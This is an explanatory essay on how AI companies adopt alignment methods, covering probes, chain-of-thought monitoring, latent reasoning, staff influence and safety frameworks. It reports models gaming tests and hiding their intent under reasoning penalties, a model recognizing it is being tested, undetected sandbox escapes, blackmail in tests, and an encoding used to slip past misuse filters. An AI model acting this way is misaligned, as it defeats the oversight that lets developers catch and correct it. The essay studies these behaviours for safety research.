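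Penalties for side effects were meant to stop a system from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. The robot loses points for each thing it changes. Suppose careful cleaning earns 10 points and moves 40 objects, while hasty cleaning earns 11 and also breaks a vase. With a penalty of p per change, the scores are

careful = 10 − 40p  
hasty = 11 − 41p

Careful cleaning beats careless cleaning only if the penalty p is above 1, and beats standing still only if p is below 0.25, so no value of p gives the right result. Researchers have designed better versions that penalize only changes the robot can't undo, but the robot then has to predict what it can undo in a real house. For a chatbot, it isn't obvious what counts as a side effect of an answer. There is no public sign that companies use these penalties to train their main language models.

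Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how goal-directed agents reason, including whether they would let people correct them and what they would do if they could rewrite their own code. It could reveal that a whole approach to alignment is mistaken, but it has not yet produced a procedure that developers could adopt in a training run.

### Did robustness have enough researchers?

Perhaps these methods failed because so few people worked on them. Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a model fail, can test that explanation because many researchers outside the alignment field have studied it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers found in searches up to November 2023, and attacks and defences formed one of the four main topic clusters. Silva and Oduro count 127 papers on robustness from 2020 to 2025 and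 another 422 on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. Those figures leave out robustness in narrow image-recognition systems, which is a large subject of its own.

Some of this work has reached released models. Developers use published attacks in testing, as DeepMind did when it checked its Gemini probes against known ways of getting around safeguards. Developers also train models on examples of attacks. About 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations used to train Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, are safety examples (7%), and some of these come from a collection of attempts to bypass safeguards.

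The more ambitious defence is adversarial training in its original form, which searches for a new attack at each training step and teaches the model to resist it. If each search takes seven extra passes through the network, training needs roughly eight times as much compute, and the model often becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. Companies publish too little about their training to show how widely they use this method, but their models still aren't robust. DeepMind built its probes partly because models trained to refuse harmful requests don't withstand determined attacks.

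So having many researchers did not ensure adoption. In robustness research, tests and training examples take fewer resources than reliable defences, which may not exist, and they spread more readily. Silva and Oduro put only 18 papers under monitoring, yet Google uses probes to monitor requests. Their count probably misses some relevant work, since many interpretability papers also study probes. Still, the comparison suggests that how well a method fits into a company's existing system can matter more than how many people work on it. Robustness may also be a harder problem, because attackers respond to each defence.

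### Why the pattern is weak evidence

| Method | Main cost to the developer | Help to the product | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles with AI feedback | Computing for critiques and comparisons | Fewer evasive answers, less labelling | Central to Claude's training |
| Probes | Data and tests for each model and policy | Very cheap screening for misuse | Gemini products |
| Documents about aligned AI | 2–4 points on capability tests in small models | Little direct help | Similar documents in Claude's training |
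| Adversarial training | Several times the computing, some accuracy | Resistance to abuse | Cheaper forms, such as attack examples |
| Debate and amplification | Many more outputs and harder judgements | Unproven | Research; parts of amplification in use |
| Inferring values from behaviour | A theory of human error | Possibly better personalization | A narrow form in RLHF |
| Penalties for side effects | Lost performance | Fewer accidents with robots | No announced use in main language models |
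| Agent foundations | Research with no procedure to add yet | None so far | None announced |

The methods in use tend to require few resources, and most of them also help the product. Tice and colleagues also list Constitutional AI among the methods that are now common at leading companies. The documents about aligned AI are a partial exception because they do little for the product directly. This suggests that companies sometimes adopt a method because it requires few resources and they also care about safety or their reputation.

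But these eight methods were chosen because there is something to say about them, and nobody has a list of all the methods that need few resources and that developers ignored. Silva and Oduro found 398 papers mainly about alignment training. If a quarter of those proposed a method that needs few resources, there would be about 100 such methods, and only a handful are known to be in use. In that case, needing few resources would improve a method's chances of adoption, but adoption would still be unlikely.

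Adoption may also be the reason a method has a low safety tax, because companies measure and reduce the cost of methods they use, while nobody has spent years making debate efficient. Secrecy makes adoption harder to judge, since a company may use a method without announcing it. The teams behind Constitutional AI and the Gemini probes also worked at the companies that adopted those methods, so they knew what would fit, had access to the models and could persuade colleagues in person. There are too few cases to separate the advantage of a low safety tax from the advantage of working at the adopting company.

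### Usefulness or understanding?

Researchers who want their work adopted might conclude that they should choose cheap, practical projects, and many have moved in that direction. According to Silva and Oduro, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. However, the 2020 shares come from only 34 papers, and the number of papers grew in both areas whose share fell, from about 6 to about 8 in agent foundations and from 19 to about 417 in interpretability. Newcomers mostly chose other subjects, and hardly any chose agent foundations. Conference counts also miss research published only on online forums.

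Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In December 2025, the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would now choose problems for their importance to the safety of very advanced AI, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. Nanda (2025) presented the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

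Much of the team's work in 2024 had been on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each will have a recognizable meaning. The team kept improving how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, but didn't know how accurate they needed to be. It learned more from trying practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers the technique good for discovering things that nobody was looking for, but gave it lower priority.

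Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, but often because the model recognized that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate then rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method. Anthropic used steering to check the model before release, so the technique was useful without being part of the product.

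Ngo objected that people rarely know in advance what an important discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual uses, let alone uses expected within ten years. Ngo also worried that much of the safety field had stopped trying to understand intelligence and settled for modest improvements. Another critic thought the pragmatic approach would displace work on understanding even if nobody intended it to. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, so if researchers are judged only by whether they beat simpler methods, the surviving projects will be those that improved a score.

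One reply to Ngo was that most progress comes from incremental work, and that the field can greatly reduce the risk without a fundamental theory. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants some of the field to keep doing it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. It recommends that people follow their curiosity for a limited time, typically a couple of weeks, and then check whether they have learned anything they can test.

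The history of probes offers some support for both exploratory research and a focus on practical results. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the layers of a network represent, and it took about a decade for them to become a safeguard in Gemini. A researcher who insisted on a practical result within two weeks might never have started this work. But the tool Google eventually used was simple, and it became reliable enough only after a team tested it on the long prompts and disguised attacks that a real product receives.

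## Can safety researchers keep a risky technique out of use?

Most of the methods that companies adopted benefited them, if only by improving their reputation. It is harder to persuade a developer to leave a technique alone, because the developer may incur a safety tax and get nothing back. The best-documented attempt concerns the reasoning that AI models write before they answer. Safety researchers want this text to stay readable and informative. It could become useless if developers penalize a model for what its reasoning contains, or replace the text with internal numbers that people can't read.

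### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the ones below. A model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in a row before it produces a token. But every new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so 1,000 tokens of working allow up to 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 steps in a row. This working, called the chain of thought, serves as the model's memory.

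*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why people can learn from the text a model writes as it reasons. Some tasks take too many steps for a model to complete without writing, so part of the reasoning has to appear in the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. The text is usually in ordinary language because models first learn from huge amounts of human writing.

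Suppose the household robot plans its work with such a model. The floor looks clean, but the reasoning includes the line "the owner never lifts the rug, so the dust can go there." A monitor, usually a second AI model, can read that line and raise an alarm before the robot acts. Korbak and colleagues cite real cases in which misbehaving models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Researchers also read the reasoning to check whether a test is faulty or whether a model has recognized that it is being tested.

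But a model can do the harmful part of its reasoning internally and write down only the harmless part, and some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning. Innocent-looking text is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the task was too hard to do without writing out the reasoning.

### What a penalty teaches

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding results. If the reward ignores the reasoning, a model gains nothing by leaving a bad plan out of its reasoning. Penalizing bad plans in the reasoning changes which behavior earns more reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 6 points on average for cleaning properly and 10 for hiding dust under the rug, because the reward model mistakes the result for a clean floor. Its makers then subtract 8 points whenever the reasoning mentions hiding dust. Hiding dust now earns 2 points on average if the reasoning mentions it, but still earns 10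 if it doesn't.

| Behaviour | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans properly | 6 | 6 |
| Hides dust and writes about it | 10 | 2 |
| Hides dust without writing about it | 10 | 10 |

Before the penalty, training encourages the robot to hide dust, but the makers can read about it in what the robot writes and correct the reward. The penalty changes this so that training encourages the robot to hide dust without writing about it. It leads to proper cleaning only if the robot can't do that, and the robot may be able to because hiding dust takes little planning.

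*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports experiments at OpenAI in which models working on coding tasks sometimes took shortcuts, such as subverting the tests meant to check their code. Monitoring the models' reasoning could catch far more of this than monitoring their actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was a weaker model. But according to OpenAI's summary, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

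Google later produced similar evidence by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

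If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but two small runs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a leading model.

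A developer can also put pressure on the reasoning without meaning to. If training rewards final answers that look good, the model may learn to make its reasoning look good too, since one network writes both. Using the reasoning to find and repair faulty training tasks could also, over many runs, favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the faults.

### What 41 researchers asked for

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues, published in July 2025, had 41 authors. Eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, six listed OpenAI and five listed Anthropic, so just over half worked at the three companies whose decisions mattered most. One author was from Meta, but none were from xAI or a Chinese developer. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

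They wanted developers to create tests of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour), publish the results with each new model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask for a ban. A developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might, for example, go back to an earlier version. One considering a design with unreadable reasoning should weigh the loss of monitorability, and document its decision if it went ahead. They even allowed that a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting for a dramatic gain in alignment, because training the reasoning directly might make models safer.

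They also declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users. More people could then spot problems, but companies would have a stronger motive to make the text look safe.

These requests were probably easier for company employees to sign than a ban would have been. They are also hard to violate, since a company could move to unreadable reasoning, publish a poor test result and still have done everything the paper asked. Some safety researchers want a stricter norm, in which no company gives up monitorability for performance.

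### What companies did

OpenAI began protecting the reasoning before either 2025 paper came out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both papers. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users so that it would not later come under pressure to supervise the text. He says OpenAI has since "strived" not to supervise the reasoning, which is weaker than saying that it never has. A secondary reason, he says, was that hiding the text made it harder for competitors to train their own models on it, so OpenAI also had a commercial motive.

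OpenAI has also done much of the measurement recommended in the position paper. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of monitorability tests. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published the following March, added a test of whether models can control what their reasoning contains. The models struggled to do so.

This test later revealed a problem at another company. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

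Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental penalty as an example of why. Anca Dragan also signed the position paper. The accident shows that a developer can break the rule unintentionally, so following it requires regular checks of what the training software can access.

Anthropic employees signed the paper too. In the November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the discussion of monitorability in the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish with their models. The reports show that the companies took up part of the request, but not whether a poor result has ever stopped a release.

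DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took another approach with R1 six months before the position paper. It showed users the model's reasoning and, during training, rewarded the model for keeping that reasoning in one language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek thought people would prefer text they could read. Because the training rewarded the form of the reasoning rather than penalizing the model for admitting to something, it is less likely to teach concealment. R1 also shows that a developer may accept slightly worse performance in exchange for readable reasoning without any safety argument.

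### Reasoning in internal states

In late 2024, Meta researchers and their colleagues published Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that lets a model reason for many steps without writing anything. Normally, a model's top layer produces a long list of numbers before each token, and choosing the token discards most of them. Coconut instead feeds the list back into the bottom layer. In tests on a small model, it took fewer steps than written reasoning and did better on a logic task that required searching among possible paths, but it did worse on school mathematics.

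The technique is attractive because a list of numbers can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. Much of that would be redundant, so the real gain must be far smaller than the nearly 4,000-fold difference. But a monitor could no longer read the sentence about the rug, and someone would have to work out what the numbers meant.

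A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, is a milder change. It still writes tokens, but runs some of its layers more than once before each one, so it can do more computation between them. If looping raises the depth from 100 steps to 200, a chain of 100,000 steps needs 500 tokens instead of 1,000, and a task of 150 steps no longer needs any written reasoning. The model would still write out part of a long plan, but could make a short one without writing any of it down.

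In September 2026 The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra used this technique. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique appeals to companies because they can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. How much cheaper isn't public. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had signed the position paper, said that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far.

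According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report. The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that it did not intend this. Hashim points out that Pachocki, in his public reply, did not deny that Astra uses looping. Pachocki said that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. So Astra may use a limited form of internal reasoning, but no leading model is known to have replaced written reasoning with something like Coconut.

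Depth is only a rough guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. If Pachocki's figure is right, extra depth probably explains only part of that increase.

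### Losing monitorability without breaking a rule

Ordinary progress may explain much of the rest. Developers first train a model to predict text, and measure its success by perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it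 calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect.

This is harder for safety researchers to address than a company breaking a promise. They can ask developers not to penalize reasoning, but they can hardly ask them not to improve at predicting text, since that is the purpose of the first stage of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks only that all the leading companies publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in their models, as OpenAI has done.

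*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's broader finding that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although this is still hard for them over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models do this without being told to.

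If written reasoning stops being useful, monitors will have to rely more on actions. AISI tested such a monitor by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the least protected version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, as 凤凰网 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, monitoring actions alone looks like a poor replacement for reading a model's reasoning.

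Developers might be able to recover some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail. A model's reasoning might leave out the relevant information, express it in a form nobody can follow, or state it plainly to a monitor that still misses it. The researchers explicitly trained models to be easier to monitor, and this worked whether or not the models' reasoning had become less informative. They have not yet established how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. If the approach holds up, a blanket rule against training the reasoning would be too strict, because it would also forbid training that makes models easier to monitor.

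### Would developers hold back anyway?

A company that leaves a technique alone may be responding to researchers, or it may have nothing to gain from the technique. Let G be what the company would gain by using it, V the value to the company of the readable reasoning it would lose, and R the further cost that safety researchers can impose, through criticism, objecting staff or pressure for regulation. The company holds back if

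G < V + R

Suppose V is $20 million and R is $10 million. If the company's gain from the technique, G, is $15 million, the company holds back even without pressure from researchers. If G is $40 million, the company uses the technique despite the pressure. The pressure changes the decision only when G is between $20 million and $30 million. So if a company holds back, we can infer that G is below $30 million, but not that the pressure had any effect.

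For penalties on reasoning, G looks small. A penalty makes the text more presentable without fixing the behaviour, and it deprives the company of a tool that Pachocki describes as extremely important for studying how its models behave in new situations. A company that knows this has good reason to keep the norm out of self-interest. But the failure is hard to notice, because the incriminating words disappear whether or not the behaviour has been fixed. Baker and colleagues may therefore have had a real effect by providing information rather than pressure. Without their study, a company could have penalized reasoning for some time before noticing the problem.

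Internal reasoning is likely to be harder to keep out of use, because G may be large and is likely to grow as the methods improve. If the report about Astra is right, a company whose chief scientist had signed the position paper took a step in this direction once it improved performance. OpenAI may have limited the depth to preserve monitoring, or because more looping didn't help. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself has warned against a race into unmonitorability. In such a race, each company could value readable reasoning and still give it up because its competitors had. Lock-in might then make the change hard to undo.

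V may be rising too. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, so a company that can't tell what its models are doing may have to slow down. Companies would then have a commercial reason to protect readable reasoning, and the norm could survive without much help from researchers.

Company records could help separate the explanations. The most direct evidence that the norm has force would be a company rejecting a deeper or unreadable model because of monitorability, even though it had beaten the chosen model on cost and performance. A company restarting an expensive training run after discovering an accidental penalty late in it would also be informative. Google's accident doesn't test this, since the run was small and the company had no plans to release the model.

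If developers who took no part in the position paper also leave their models' reasoning alone and keep it in text, the simplest explanation is that the alternatives aren't yet profitable. If one of them sells a cheaper model that reasons in internal states, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still decline to copy it, then the norm is holding even though it costs those companies money.

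## How do people, tests and rules give a small field influence?

A few people usually decide whether a company adopts a technique. Alignment researchers can try to influence that decision by taking jobs at the company, testing its models from outside or helping governments write rules for it.

### Few people know how to build a leading model

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, reports one engineer's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. This is anecdotal, and the commentary adds that the number has grown. But even several thousand would be a small part of the roughly 100,000 people in machine learning research. Companies have paid the most sought-after researchers $5 million or more a year, so they have good reason to listen when such people object.

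Staff at AI companies have pushed back against military contracts and asked American regulators to investigate their employer. Their greatest success came after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Altman got his job back. That power belonged to the staff as a whole, so safety researchers can use it only if their colleagues agree with them or they hold posts that would be hard to fill.

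Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and the safety of very advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Wiblin in December 2025 that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe on a technical level. Shah runs such a team, but his reason is practical. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps 100 requirements, such as speaking many languages and answering quickly. A change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at meeting any of the others.

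Suppose a change has a 2% chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, independently of the rest. The chance that it damages at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A filter that sits outside the model and affects only five requirements has about a 10% chance of doing so. This helps explain why companies find filters easier to add than new training methods. People inside the company also have an advantage, because outsiders can't find and repair the damage. Shah says that DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time, and that his team now needs people who will get an obvious improvement into Gemini more than it needs new ideas. He advises outsiders to think of companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to explain exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else.

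### Irving's move to DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind is the best-documented case of one safety researcher changing the direction of a leading company. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, Mallaby (2026) writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" toward language models.

Irving had to argue against one of DeepMind's founding beliefs. According to an excerpt from the book in UX Magazine, Hassabis's original business plan listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among influential mistakes. Hassabis thought that a system that had only read about a glass would not know how heavy it was or what would happen if someone dropped it. He believed it would need a robot body or a simulated world to learn that. Irving replied with an argument from a paper he had written at OpenAI. "Language Is Enough" argued that the people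 who write text have lived in the world, so their writing already contains much of what they learned from it.

Irving also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, its best-known model at the time. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he could warn them that they were falling behind. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started building Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Others took over making it bigger, and Irving moved on to Sparrow.

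Ngo gives the same account in *What just happened?*, but it isn't fully independent, because he quotes Mallaby's book for part of it, though he did work at DeepMind at the time. He also corrects the book, which includes Christiano among the people who favoured aggressive scaling at OpenAI. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

Other evidence supports the outline. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving says that he, Christiano and Dario Amodei turned to language at OpenAI because their safety methods required people and machines to talk problems through. He continued this work at DeepMind by "scaling up models and then tuning them for safety algorithms". *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher, DeepMind's language model.

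Hassabis doesn't mention Irving when he explains his change of mind in the excerpt. In conversations after ChatGPT's release, he talks about what language models turned out to be able to do. One of his explanations, that the models learn about the world from people who have experienced it, is close to Irving's. Irving probably got the work started well before Hassabis was convinced. If so, a researcher may need only a manager's permission to try something.

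It is harder to say how long DeepMind would have taken without Irving. In mid-2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and DeepMind would then have seen that it was behind. Irving's inside knowledge therefore probably sped DeepMind up by months rather than years. His experience may have mattered more, because a company that decides to build a language model still needs people who have done it before. But DeepMind had commercial and scientific reasons to want language models, so the case is weaker evidence about whether one person could persuade it to accept a safety tax.

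### When managers refuse

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team never received that share and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

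The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power that OpenAI already had. If the company's total tripled over the next year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both of the team's leaders left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time, a disagreement Fortune also reported.

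Few safety researchers will hold more senior posts than Sutskever and Leike did, yet their team still depended on other people for chips. Managers can stop a project that needs thousands of chips by giving them to someone else, without having to argue that the research is wrong.

OpenAI has since closed several other teams. The Next Web lists AGI Readiness, which ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and Mission Alignment, which ended in February 2026. Mission Alignment had a different job from Superalignment, though The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven members were tasked with promoting the company's stated mission, and that all of them moved to other teams. Closing a team doesn't always end its work. OpenAI has done much of the research on monitoring models' reasoning since Superalignment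 closed. But without a team of their own, safety researchers have nobody whose main job is to defend their budget.

Irving now thinks many safety researchers should leave AI companies for governments or nonprofits. He told the podcast host Reed in June 2026 that companies already have many such researchers, so each additional one achieves less, and that colleagues would partly make up for those who left. He also thinks fewer than ten people, mainly company chiefs and national leaders, could slow AI development substantially if they agreed to. Irving has followed his own advice, moving first to the UK's AISI and then to a new nonprofit. His advice is hard to reconcile with Shah's view, unless those who leave are mostly people whose work can be done outside a company.

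### Would a quarter of the staff be enough?

Some experiments suggest that a minority can change a group's convention without any authority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random, showed each pair a face and asked both people to name it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

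In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name by the end. In the other five, they made up 25 to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A simplified version of their model shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose people remember the last 12 names they heard and use whichever was more common, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If a share C of the group always uses the new name, and a share x of everyone else currently uses it, the chance of hearing it in any one encounter is

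p = C + (1 − C) × x

When C is 20%, few people hear the new name often enough to switch, and x stays at about 2%. When C is 25%, about 3% switch at first. They make the new name more common, so more people switch, and this continues until everybody has. The tipping point is about 24% in this version and 24.3% for large groups in Centola and colleagues' own model.

They warn that 25% is not a universal figure. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) cites estimates from 3.5% to 40%. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), Iacopini, Petri and colleagues modeled the process and found that a very small minority could be enough if people seldom change their views. The result in their model also depends on how many people interact at once.

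Unlike the members of these groups, people in an AI company don't have equal power, so one manager who controls the chips can keep everyone on the old method or move them all to a new one. The two names in the experiment were also equally good, whereas a safer training method may cost more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a similar game among language models, some of which were more inclined toward one name than the other. Overturning the favoured name took a larger minority. With one model, the group abandoned the less favoured name even without confederates. A method with a heavy safety tax is like the less favoured name.

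If the 25% threshold did apply, the four companies in the 2026 staff count would need about 2,750 safety researchers among their 11,000 employees, and they had 373. A team of 20 would need only five, so the experiments are more relevant to habits that colleagues settle among themselves, such as which tests to run before reporting a result, than to decisions about what the whole company builds.

Surveys suggest that many machine learning researchers sympathize with safety research. In 2016, 47% of those who answered one survey thought that society should give AI safety research higher priority. The figure was 68% in a 2019 survey and about 70% in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. Fewer than one in five of the people invited to the two later surveys replied, and those who care about the subject may have been more likely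 to do so. Agreeing with a survey question also takes much less commitment than the confederates showed in the experiment, where they used the new name every time, even when nobody else did.

### From outside tests to company frameworks

Outsiders can also influence a company by showing what its models do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began as a small team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. In early 2023 the team tested whether GPT-4 could obtain money and copy itself to other computers without help, and found that it could not. The team then worked on what companies should do when a later model could do these things.

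METR, a research team, proposed that AI companies write frameworks in advance that name a dangerous ability, the tests for it, and the safeguards the company will adopt if a model has it. Anthropic adopted such a framework in September 2023 and credited METR with helping to develop it. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Other researchers were proposing similar ideas, and companies may have hoped to avoid stricter laws, so the frameworks would probably have appeared without METR, but later and with different tests.

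Anthropic's framework changed how it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help did about two and a half times as well as those who had only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold in its framework, so it released the model with filters that screened for help with such weapons, and with stronger protection against theft.

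Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart then attacked the filters and found a way to encode harmful requests so that the filters didn't detect them. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards in response, instead of just blocking that encoding. This case supports Irving's statement to Reed that AISI had strengthened companies' safeguards.

All of these changes were to safeguards against misuse. The clearest example for alignment is the training data Anthropic wrote after Claude models blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, so outsiders can claim less credit.

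A test is more likely to change a method if it produces material that developers can train on. Irving described one such test at DeepMind to Filan. One language model writes as many as a million questions meant to provoke another into a bad answer, and a classifier picks out the answers that look harmful. Suppose 100 of the million answers are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. People then check about 10,000 answers instead of a million. Their corrections are used to train a better classifier, and the process repeats.

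Outside researchers can also affect how a company judges its own methods. Shah said the external work most useful to DeepMind had been research on AI control by Redwood Research, a small nonprofit. Redwood distinguishes untrusted models, which are capable enough that they might work against their developers, from trusted models, which are probably too weak to do so. It measured the safety and usefulness of different arrangements, such as having a trusted model check an untrusted one's work. DeepMind had already planned to monitor its models, but Shah expects it to rely on this kind of argument when it makes the case that Gemini is safe to use inside the company.

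Companies still decide what a test result means. Shah told Wiblin that people worry too much about testing for dangerous abilities just before each release, because abilities grow fairly smoothly and developers can anticipate them. A model's tendency to misbehave can change much more between versions. He said that before every launch, DeepMind tests for present-day harms, such as helping someone write a suicide note, and would cancel the launch if the results were bad enough.

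A company can also reorganize the people who do the testing. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the job just as well, but people who also have other work now have to produce any result that would delay a launch.

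### What companies have to do

Anthropic's 2023 framework included a promise to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. The framework led Anthropic to add filters and security, which cost far less than pausing would have while competitors continued. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. So a voluntary framework can get a company to accept moderate costs, but the company can rewrite it before the costs become severe.

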